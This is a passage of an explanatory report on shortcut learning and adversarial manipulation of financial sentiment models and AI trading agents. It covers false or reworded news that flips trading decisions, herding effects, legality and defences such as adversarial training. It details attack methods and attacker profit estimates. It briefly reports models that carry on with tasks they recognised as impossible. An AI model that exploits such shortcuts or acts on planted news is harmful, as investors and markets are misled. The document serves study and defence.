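Training rewards a model for correct answers on past examples, however it reaches them. If "rose" nearly always appears in good news, a sentiment model can do well by detecting that word, without comparing this year's profit with last year's. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

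One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Language models also rely on surface features. BERT, on which FinBERT is based, beat chance at choosing the correct line of argument partly by detecting the word "not".

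### A model with two features

Suppose a model scores headlines like this:

score = 2 × cue + 1 × meaning

The cue is +1 if the headline contains a word usually found with good news and −1 if it contains a word usually found with bad news. The meaning is +1 if the news really is good and −1 if it is bad. The system buys when the score is positive and sells when it is negative.

"Halden narrowed its net loss to $2 million from $5 million" has +1 for both the cue and the meaning, so the score is 2 + 1 = 3 and the system buys. "Halden's net loss fell to $2 million from $5 million" is equally good news, but "fell" changes the cue to −1. The model still uses the meaning, but it gives the cue twice as much weight, so the score is −2 + 1 = −1 and the system sells.

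Ordinary test data can hide a model's reliance on a surface cue. If the cue and the meaning agree in 95 of 100 test headlines, a model that follows the cue scores 95%, even though it fails every time the cue misleads. If they agree in all 100, it scores 100%, the same as a better model that gives the cue a weight of 1 and the meaning a weight of 2.

*FinBERT* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, reports 97% accuracy on sentences that all annotators labelled the same way. The most common error occurred in sentences that gave two figures without a word such as "increased", for example a pre-tax loss of €0.3 million compared with €2.2 million. Leippold and Turetken's attack later exploited this error. Somebody had to read the errors to find the pattern, because the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed it.

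A model can give a cue more weight because the cue is easier to learn. Detecting "increased" requires recognising only one word, while interpreting the €0.3 million sentence requires finding both numbers, matching them to the right periods, comparing them and recognising that a smaller loss is good.

Once the model has learned the cue, it learns other features more slowly. Under the most common training objective, cross-entropy, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. For a good-news headline, that probability is 1 / (1 + e^score). The cue alone can raise the score from 0 to 2, which lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.12. Headlines with a misleading cue still push the model towards using the meaning, but they are rare. Collecting more headlines may not help, because a larger collection usually contains the same correlation.

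### Fragile features can be useful

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that many attacks work because models have learned something true about their data. They measure a feature's usefulness by multiplying its value by the correct label (+1 or −1) and averaging over the data. A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

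They measure robustness by taking the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. If the attacker can always swap "narrowed" and "fell", the cue's average drops to −1. The meaning's average stays at 1, provided the attacker can't change the facts. Ordinary training uses only the average without an attacker, so it doesn't distinguish robust features from fragile ones.

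Their main experiment tested whether fragile features contain real information. The researchers changed photographs very slightly so that a standard network misclassified them, then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. For example, they labelled a dog "cat" if the network classified it as a cat. They trained a new network on these images, which all looked mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

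| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, the same wrong label for every image of a class | 43.7% |

With ten classes, guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence because the visible features there consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the network can only have got its correct answers from the tiny changes.

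The researchers also built a training set that kept only the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on that set produced a network that was accurate and much harder to fool. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive features from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. The altered BHP tweet, in which "exercised" replaced "filled", could be either kind. "BREAKING" is more clearly a feature of the data, since it appears in real urgent news.

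### Do larger and reasoning models still take shortcuts?

Larger models have overcome some of the simplest shortcuts. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) also found that FinBERT misclassifies phrases such as "smaller loss" and "falling costs". *Instruct-FinGPT* (2023) gives examples of a language model with 7 billion parameters correctly treating an increase in earnings per share as good news when FinBERT did not. But newer models have failed on other questions that contain a prominent cue.

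One such question, which spread on social media in February 2026, was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the question to measure how a cue, the short distance, competes with an unstated fact, the need for the car.

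One experiment compared seven open models' preference for walking to a car wash with their preference for walking to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference declined with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had determined the car-wash answer, distance would have made no difference to it.

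Six of the models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The two-feature model behaves the same way, because the unstated fact adds to the score without overruling the cue. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but mainly because it showed little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

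Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair differed in one fact, such as whether someone had to move a couch or a lamp, and an unstated constraint made the more demanding option necessary in only one of them. The table shows how often five of the ten models chose that option.

| | Chosen when necessary | Chosen when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
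| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The best models came close to the human raters, although the human figures are probably too favourable because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a perfect score on a test with only the first version of each question, but the pairs showed that some of its correct answers came from a general preference for the demanding option. Similarly, an agent that ignores every alarming headline would pass a test made up entirely of hoaxes.

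*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks with distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining the task in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and the older reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in 23.8%. These rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that a strong reasoning model had already failed.

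The models often had the knowledge they needed, and could usually supply the missing fact when researchers asked about it without the distracting task. Even when GLM-5.1 noticed that a task was impossible, it went ahead 86% of the time. A model may therefore trade on a news report even after recognising a suspicious feature in it.

The two studies differ on whether better prompts help. Wu and colleagues found that simple prompts removed much of the problem, while only one of Li and colleagues' 12 preplanned comparisons showed an improvement. The different tests may explain this. Every task in the first study was impossible, so a prompt that made a model more likely to flag a problem in any task could raise its score. In the paired test, the same prompt would have lowered its score on the questions without a hidden constraint.

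Wording also still affects models' answers. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small models to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. Rewrites that kept the meaning, such as changing active sentences to passive, typically shifted the answers of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 0.6 to 1.2 points and those of the 12-billion-parameter version by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

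In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of multiple-choice answers also affected the scores of models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. Part of this effect comes from the tests themselves. Two small models, trained on the same material in English and in Spanish, scored 71.6% and 66.3% when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers, but both scored about 33% when they wrote their own answers.

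Reinforcement learning can also create shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching and maths problems by running code, and added a marker resembling a web index number to some of the factual questions. When the marker later appeared in maths problems, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by 20 points on one test set and 39 on another. Code-related markers added to maths problems in training had almost no such effect when they appeared in factual questions. The agents had improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at maths, so shortcuts may form mainly where a model is learning successfully. An agent trained on trading profits might similarly learn to associate "BREAKING" with selling, though the study did not test trading.

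Models can also take shortcuts when they write out their reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models trained to solve arithmetic problems such as (a − b) × c in steps. They skipped the subtraction more often when c made the answer easy to guess, for example when c was zero. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models often skip intermediate steps in this way.

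The strongest current models are newer than any tested in these studies. They may take fewer shortcuts, since larger and newer models generally did better, but an attacker needs only one shortcut that still works.

### When two models disagree about meaning

Leippold and Turetken looked for paraphrases that moved FinBERT's embedding a long way but, by another model's measure, barely changed the meaning. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) develops the mathematics of such attacks for small changes in wording.

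Let u be a small change, written as a list of amounts in different directions. The attacker wants to move the target model's embedding as far as possible, while moving the embedding of a second model, which stands in for meaning, by no more than a limit η:

maximise uᵀAu, subject to uᵀBu ≤ η²

For a change u, uᵀAu is the squared distance that the target's embedding moves, and uᵀBu is the squared distance that the stand-in's moves. The largest possible value of uᵀAu is η²λ, where λ, the largest generalised eigenvalue of A and B, is the highest ratio of uᵀAu to uᵀBu that any change can achieve.

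Suppose there are only two independent kinds of rewording. A sensitivity is the distance an embedding moves for one unit of change.

| Kind of rewording | Target's sensitivity | Stand-in's sensitivity | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a word such as "narrowed" | 3 | 0.5 | (3 / 0.5)² = 36 |
| Reordering the sentence | 1 | 2 | (1 / 2)² = 0.25 |

If the stand-in may move by at most 0.1, the attacker can make 0.2 units of word replacement, which moves the target by 0.6. Using the whole limit on reordering allows only 0.05 units, which moves the target by 0.05. Splitting the squared limit equally between the two changes moves the target by about 0.43. The best attack therefore only replaces words, and λ is 36.

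Moving the embedding a long way doesn't necessarily change the label, because the movement may not be towards the boundary between two labels. Suppose the sentence is 0.3 from the boundary. The attacker needs a limit of 0.3 / 6 = 0.05 if only replacing words brings it closer, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 if only reordering does. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this required limit as an index of fragility, where a low value means the sentence's label is easy to change.

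They tested the index on 190 Financial PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly, using a small Sentence-BERT model as a proxy for meaning. Leippold and Turetken's method supplied paraphrases, typically about 35 per sentence, and 185 sentences were usable in this part of the test. Given one sentence that flipped within a typical limit and one that did not, the index ranked the flipped one as more fragile 91% of the time. Its rank correlation with the smallest change that flipped a sentence was 0.58.

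This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated the index from the same paraphrases they used to test it. Testing it on a different set would be more convincing. The index also includes the distance to the boundary, and sentences close to the boundary should be easy to flip anyway. Comparing the index with that distance alone would show how much the geometry adds.

The formula is also a poor guide to how many sentences' labels an attacker can flip. It implied that about 97% of sentences were vulnerable at the largest limits, but searching all the available paraphrases flipped only about 39%. The formula assumes that embeddings move in proportion to the change, which exaggerates the effect of larger changes. The paraphrases also varied little in the direction that mattered most for the label. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning and flips the label proves that a sentence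 is vulnerable, but failing to find one is therefore only weak evidence that the sentence is safe.

The approach depends on how sensitive the stand-in is to changes in meaning. If its embedding hardly moves when "rose" becomes "fell", the calculation treats a reversal of the facts as a harmless paraphrase. If a change affects the target but not the stand-in at all, λ has no upper limit.

### Four causes of the same failure

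A model can respond wrongly to a small change in its input for at least four reasons, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Models may rely on surface features because the encoding of their inputs has lost information. If two different order books produce the same average, a model that receives only the average can't distinguish them, however well it is trained. A sentiment score also loses information, because it doesn't record which kind of news it came from. According to *Beyond Sentiment* (2026), positive sentiment predicts different market outcomes in an earnings report and in a policy announcement.

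The same study shows that the scores can also contain information that the next step cannot use. A linear model, which gives each FinBERT output a fixed weight, reached an F1 score of 0.230 out of 1 when predicting the market outcome. A model made of decision trees reached 0.576 with the same outputs. The hybrid system of Rizvani and colleagues also gives sentiment a fixed weight, so it may miss some of the information in FinBERT's outputs.

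Another cause is a shortcut in the training data. In training headlines about shrinking losses, the choice between "fell" and "narrowed" helps to predict the label. It would not help if these headlines used both words equally often.

Balancing the data in this way does not remove a cue that is useful in any genuine sample. For example, real reports of an arrest usually name the investigators. Models rely on such cues because ordinary training minimises the average error on the data as they are, without accounting for attackers. Ilyas and colleagues describe an alternative that minimises the average error after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input.

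In the two-feature model, a good headline scores 3 whether the weights on the cue and the meaning are 2 and 1 or 1 and 2. If the cue and the meaning always agree in the training data, ordinary training doesn't favour either pair. An attacker who reverses the cue lowers the score to −1 with the first pair but only to +1 with the second, so the second model still buys. An objective that includes the attacker would favour the second pair.

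Finally, some facts can't be verified from text alone. Suppose two news sites publish the sentence "Halden's chief executive resigned this morning", one truthfully and one not. A model that receives only the sentence has the same input in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. Wang and Saxena make this point about real and invented reports of an arrest, which the agent could tell apart only from the report's origin or from its own market data. A more capable model may recognise an implausible story, but a resignation is plausible, so even a model that understood language perfectly would fail here.

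### Is it wrong to trust a named source?

In Wang and Saxena's test, a false arrest report stopped working once it no longer named a source. A careful analyst would also give more weight to a report that names its source, because sources are evidence, so this result doesn't necessarily show a weakness.

Suppose that 50 of 100 reports of resignations are true, and that the false ones are mostly careless rumours. If 45 of the true reports and 15 of the false ones name a source, a report with a named source has a 75% chance of being true. A model that ignored whether a report named a source would lose useful information. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, notes a similar loss in image recognition, where removing fragile features made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural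 images.

The objection holds for ordinary news, but the 75% depends on who writes the false reports. An attacker who knows that sources matter will always name one. If all 50 false reports name a source, 45 of the 95 reports with a source are true, or 47%. The agent would then do slightly better by ignoring the source than by treating it as evidence that a report is true.

Attribution to an official source is a weak cue because anyone can add "according to federal investigators" to a post. Publishing through a news agency's own account is much harder, so it is better evidence, though not proof. In 2013, hackers had to take over the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report about the White House there. The S&P 500 index of large US companies then lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

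An agent must receive the publisher's identity separately from the text to give more weight to a story published by the Associated Press than to one that only mentions the AP.

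## When can one message move many accounts at once?

A single agent's order has almost no effect on a share price, but thousands of similar orders might move it. One message can trigger such orders if it reaches many accounts, the models running those accounts respond by trading in the same direction, and their orders reach the exchange within a short time. There is some evidence for each condition, but very little about how often all three occur together.

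### How agreement adds up

Suppose that 10,000 accounts each trade $16,000 worth of Halden Pumps shares, which is about what Wang and Saxena's test agent spent after false good news. The price depends mainly on the net flow, the value of the accounts' purchases minus the value of their sales. If every account buys, the net flow is $160 million. If each account independently buys or sells at random, most of the trades cancel out and the net flow is typically about $1.6 million in either direction.

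Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation r between the directions of any two accounts' trades. It is 0 if the accounts act independently and 1 if they always trade the same way. A trade of size q that is equally likely to be a purchase or a sale has a variance of q². N independent trades have a total variance of Nq², and correlation adds rq² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of accounts. The square root of the total is the standard deviation of the net flow:

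standard deviation = q × √(N(1 + (N − 1)r))

| Correlation r | How often two accounts agree | Typical net flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $1.6 million |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | $5.3 million |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | $16 million |
| 0.1 | 55% | $51 million |
| 1 | 100% | $160 million |

When any two accounts agree 55% of the time, 10,000 of them produce about 30 times the net flow of independent accounts, even though a single pair would look almost unrelated. For large N, net flow is close to Nq√r, so doubling the number of accounts doubles the flow. If the accounts were independent, it would grow by only 41%.

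The formula describes the typical outcome over many messages. For a single message, it is simpler to count buyers and sellers. If a false report makes 48% of the accounts buy and the rest do nothing, the net flow is about $77 million. In Wang and Saxena's test with imitated market events, the decision changed in the intended direction in 48% of runs.

### How many accounts could a message reach?

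In 2026, the US broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts to trade shares. Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. The same agents can place live orders elsewhere through open programming interfaces. These products make the 10,000 accounts in the example plausible, but Wang and Saxena do not estimate how many such accounts exist, and they point out that people with a profitable agent have a reason to keep it private.

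Some people build their own trading systems. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded before describes building a system that reads news feeds, Reddit and Twitter and trades on prediction markets around the clock. The commentary cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on the prediction market Polymarket. That figure may be a poor guide to stock exchanges, where trading by agents is newer.

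The hydrologist argues that regulators watch banks and overlook thousands of private agents that use the same few models. The concern is reasonable, but the commentary gives no data on which models the agents use. The hydrologist also argues that a bot trading $10,000 adds to correlation risk in the same way as one trading $10 million. But net flow in the formula above is proportional to trade size, so it would take a thousand of the smaller bots to match the larger one.

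Financial firms use agents more cautiously. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, published a survey in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered it in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also reports on the survey: 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover only the firms that took part, and they include every use of agents, from customer service to trading.

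There is even less evidence about which feeds the agents read. Wang and Saxena assume that thousands of agents share the same public sources. Agents with different feeds could still receive the same false story, because news sites and social media accounts copy each other.

### Do different models make the same trade?

If all 10,000 accounts had the same model, prompt and holdings, they would probably make nearly identical trades. Accounts with different models might also make similar trades, since Wang and Saxena's false headlines worked on models from three companies.

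The success rates alone don't determine how often the models agreed. GPT-4o mini changed its decision in 60% of trials and GPT-4.1 mini in 70%, so both could have changed in between 30% and 60% of trials. Estimating r would require comparing the models' orders message by message.

Wang and Saxena's survey cites two studies that compared the outputs of different models more directly. In one, the share-price predictions of eight language models tended to vary together. In the other, ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Under the usual formula for this effective number, N / (1 + (N − 1)r), that implies a correlation r of about 0.68. If the trades of 10,000 accounts were that closely correlated, the typical net flow would be about $132 million. The real figure could be much lower, because agents that make the same forecast may still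 differ in their cash, holdings and trading rules.

Agreement also depends on the message. When Wang and Saxena's invented events changed a decision, the new decision matched the intended direction 97% of the time for news about management, insiders and short-sellers, 91% for regulatory and legal news, and 52% for vague reports about investor mood. A specific false claim therefore seems more likely than a vague one to push many accounts the same way, although this test used only GPT-4o mini.

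*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which all the language-model traders received the same misleading commentary. The models normally helped keep the price close to the asset's underlying value. When the commentary discredited the information about that value, they traded against that information, and adding more models made the distortion worse. The market became less stable than one made up entirely of uninformed traders.

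That simulation shows that adding accounts gives no protection when they all make the same mistake, because their errors do not cancel out. The agents shared their misinformation by design, so the experiment does not show how often real agents would.

Whether accounts move together also depends on the type of AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an option after a bad experience and so never discovers that it is usually good. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund, and they disagreed when the fund's condition was middling.

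This result is some evidence that language models don't always act as a herd. But the simulation gave them no false news, and they agreed only in the case with a clear answer. A report that Halden's chief executive has been arrested also seems to give a clear answer, which may be why such claims work so well.

### Would the orders arrive together?

When orders arrive over several hours, other traders have time to respond and Halden has time to deny a false report. Agents that check the news at different intervals would place their orders at different times. Differences in design would also spread orders out, since a simple agent needs one model call while TradingAgents takes more than four minutes per decision.

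Orders can still bunch together when systems wait for the market to open. The hybrid system of Rizvani and colleagues trades at the next opening, and Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation filled orders the same way. If Halden's false news appears in the evening, such systems may process it hours apart and still all trade at 9:30 the next morning. An overnight denial would help only if the systems read the news again before the opening.

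### What $160 million does to a price

An exchange has a limited number of shares on offer near the current price. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more, which raises the price. This effect is called price impact. Other traders add to it when they treat the purchase as a sign that the buyer knows something.

A common rule of thumb is that the price moves in proportion to the square root of the order flow:

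price move ≈ daily volatility × √(net flow / value of shares traded per day)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price change. The table compares a large company with Halden, assuming that the large company has $10 billion in daily trading and 1.5% daily volatility, and that Halden has $200 million and 3%.

| Net flow from 10,000 accounts | Move in the large company | Move in Halden |
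|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million (independent) | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| $51 million (r = 0.1) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| $160 million (all agree) | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The same orders would barely move the large company's price, but would move Halden's by almost as much as it moves in a typical day. The estimate for Halden is rough because $160 million is 80% of a normal day's trading in its shares, and because the rule is based mainly on large investors who split their orders over hours or days. Orders that arrive within seconds would probably move the price further, at least for a short time.

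Wang and Saxena multiply their estimate for one agent's order, $5 to $20, by the number of agents, which gives about $100,000 for 10,000 accounts. This treats each order as if it were the only one in the market. When many agents buy at once, each also pays for the price rise the others cause, and Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the cost grows faster than the number of agents once their orders cluster.

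A price move can also trigger further orders. Suppose the 10,000 accounts buy Halden shares at an average of $10.20 after false good news, and each agent sets an automatic sale for 2% below its purchase price. Halden then denies the report and the price returns to $10.00, about the level that triggers the sales. The accounts sell about $157 million of shares, which may push the price well below where it started. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, lists simultaneous stop-loss sales of this kind as a plausible risk when agents use similar strategies.

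In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena fed recorded decisions by language models into a simulated market to find how many agents must agree to cause a crash. The result depends on how many other traders the simulation includes and how they behave. No known study has measured this number on a real exchange.

### Two false reports that moved the whole market

The 2013 report of explosions at the White House came from the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% in three minutes, an estimated loss of $136 billion. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the report, and the index recovered nearly all of its losses within a few more minutes, but people who had sold near the bottom did not get their money back.

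On 7 April 2025, posts on X falsely claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs for every country except China. The television channel CNBC read out the claim and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, was up 3.4% within minutes. The index dropped again after the White House called the report fake news, and it finished the day 0.2% lower.

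Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries but not China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. Even someone who bought at the peak price during the false report would have been ahead by that evening. A model that classified the claim by its plausibility could reasonably have labelled it true.

Nobody has established how much of either move was due to software that read the news. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many such programs responded in 2013. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of US share trading, but this describes a later market and doesn't separate programs that read news from those that only follow prices. Programs that don't read news also make a fall worse when they sell because the price is dropping, or when they withdraw their usual offers to buy because prices are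 moving too fast.

The two cases show that a false message can move the share prices of hundreds of companies before anyone corrects it. People also reacted to both reports, so automation may not have been necessary. The corrections came quickly because journalists and officials were watching. A false report about Halden might go uncorrected for longer, though fewer people would trade on it.

### What the Bank of England expects

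The Bank of England has become more concerned about trading agents, though it still describes their use as limited. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding, in which many traders make the same move, as a possible risk. In April 2026, the committee concluded that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

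In her June speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings during a crisis. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reports that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though Breeden expected this could change quickly. The Bank was considering controls that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

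By November, Hall was warning more specifically that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on 26 November. It describes recent incidents as further evidence that both individual agents and groups of agents are hard to control. It also warns that reliance on the same technologies and providers is linking financial firms more closely.

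According to Business Quarter, the November assessment still described the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited. It also noted that harm could arise even if every agent did what its owner intended. That applies to the Halden example, where each agent follows a sensible instruction to buy on good news.

These assessments are expert judgements, and the Bank is trying to obtain better evidence. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, will compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market to identify the conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It studies how managers divide money between investments over time, so its results may be less useful for understanding how they react in the first few minutes after a false headline.

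### What could break up the herd?

Even identical models make different trades when their accounts hold different assets. An account that owns no Halden shares cannot sell them unless it can short them, and one with no spare cash cannot buy more. In Wang and Saxena's test of GPT-5, false reports of an arrest or of accounting fraud never changed the model's decision on the two stocks it didn't own. On the three stocks it owned, the reports changed its decision in 33% to 100% of trials. The stocks differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that one message would move only some of the accounts using the same model.

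Owners also write different prompts. The same messages that changed 70% of decisions in aggressive mode changed 28% in conservative mode. However, a conservative prompt mostly leads accounts to do nothing instead of trading. If 28% of the 10,000 accounts buy and none sell, the net flow is still $45 million. Variety reduces the danger much more when it makes some accounts buy while others sell.

Professional traders are the most likely to take the other side. If Halden's price jumps by 2.7% on a false report, a trader who doubts the report can sell at the higher price and buy back later. Many professional traders are still human. Those in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) predict that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships will keep people in the job for some time. They have an obvious interest in that forecast, but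 it fits the Bank of England's view of current use.

This protection is weakest when it is most needed, in the first minute after a report of an arrest. The professionals don't yet know whether the good news is true either, and they would lose money by selling to 10,000 eager buyers if it were. They are therefore likely to demand a higher price or wait. As in April 2025, the price may correct only after somebody checks the facts.

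Exchanges can also pause trading, which gives people time to do that. US exchanges usually pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moves more than about 5% from its recent average and stays there. They allow smaller companies a wider range. They halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. Neither rule would have stopped the 2.7% jump in Halden. The market-wide rule did not apply to the two false reports, since one caused a fall of only 1% and the other caused a rise.

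The hydrologist in the CNA commentary proposes halting trading before the price moves when many orders come from agents with the same underlying model. An exchange can't currently tell which model produced an order, so brokers would have to label each order with its model. The rule would also stop agents from reacting together to true news, when moving quickly in the same direction is correct.

### Who could profit, and is it legal?

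The easiest way to profit is to buy Halden shares, publish the false good news and sell to the agents, but the size of the attacker's position limits the profit. With $100,000 in shares, a 2.7% rise is worth $2,700 before costs. Earning $1 million would take about $37 million in shares, almost a fifth of a normal day's trading, and trading that many would use up much of the gain. Options need less money up front, but an unusual bet placed just before a false report is an obvious lead for investigators.

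Wang and Saxena's threat model assumes an attacker with no money, who could not profit this way, but they suggest that a wealthier party might trade on the predictable orders. Other attackers may not want a profit, as the Syrian hackers' attack shows.

Spreading false information to move a price was illegal long before trading agents existed. In the US, the SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements about important facts in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The SEC must show that the person intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless about the truth. Courts interpret the connection with trading broadly, so someone who deceives investors can break the rule without making any trades.

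The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers anyone who spreads information, including rumours, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about a security's price. It applies only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. This makes it easier to hold someone liable for carelessly repeating a false report than under the American standard, although the regulation makes allowance for press freedom in cases involving journalists.

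The owners of the agents would normally have broken neither rule, because they believed the news and placed genuine orders. Rules against spoofing do not apply to the attacker either, because nobody placed an order intending to cancel it. The attacker's offence is the false report, whether a person or a program read it first.

The law is less clear about a true statement worded to mislead a model, as when Halden reports lower sales without the word "fell". US and EU rules can cover misleading statements as well as false ones, but a regulator would have to argue that a sentence was misleading even though any careful person could understand it.

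## Can training make a trading model less sensitive to surface changes?

If an investor's model misses a drop in Halden's sales because the company's statement avoids the word "fell", the investor can retrain the model to depend less on that word, without waiting for a court to decide whether the statement was misleading. One method, robustness regularisation, adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model for changing its output when its input changes slightly or is reworded without a change in meaning.

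Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to minimise its average loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. In the formulas below, L(x, y) is the loss on input x when the correct answer is y, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

### Adversarial training, gradient penalties and consistency penalties

Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst version of each input that an attacker could produce:

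minimise the average of max L(x + d, y), where the maximum covers every allowed change d

For each example, the training program searches for the input change that raises the loss most, usually with the same gradient method that attackers use. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input. This worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus the extra loss that an attacker can cause, so training penalizes that extra loss. Ten search steps per example make training roughly ten times slower.

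A gradient penalty avoids the search:

minimise the average of L(x, y) + β × |∇ₓL(x, y)|²

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so the penalty is large when a tiny change in the input would change the loss a lot. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) lists gradient regularisation among the less computationally demanding defences for financial models. However, the penalty measures sensitivity only to very small changes, and changes to words can't be made arbitrarily small.

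A consistency penalty is better suited to text:

minimise the average of L(x, y) + β × D(f(x), f(x′))

In this formula, x′ is a paraphrase of x, f is the model's output, and D measures the difference between two outputs. Suppose a model gives "Halden narrowed its net loss" a 0.9 probability of being good news and "Halden's net loss fell" a probability of 0.3. If D is the squared difference, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36. The penalty is zero when the outputs are the same, even if both are wrong, so the objective still needs the ordinary training loss.

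### The worst case for a linear model

For a linear model, simple algebra gives the worst case without a search. The score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the correct answer y is +1 or −1. The margin, y × score, is positive when the model is right.

If an attacker changes input xᵢ by dᵢ, the margin changes by y × wᵢ × dᵢ. When dᵢ can be at most e in either direction, the most harmful choice lowers the margin by e × |wᵢ|. The attacker can make that choice separately for every input, so the reductions add up:

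worst-case margin = ordinary margin − e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

In the earlier price model, the absolute weights add up to 1, so price changes of up to 0.2 cents can lower the margin by up to 0.2 cents. That is twice the original margin of 0.1 cents, which is why the gradient attack flipped the forecast.

Rewording a headline can change the cue but not the facts. In the earlier two-feature model, the cue can go from +1 to −1, a change of 2, while the meaning stays the same, so the worst-case margin is the ordinary margin minus twice the absolute weight on the cue. The table compares two pairs of weights on a good-news headline, with the loss calculated as log(1 + e^(−margin)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

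| Weights on cue and meaning | Ordinary margin | Worst-case margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
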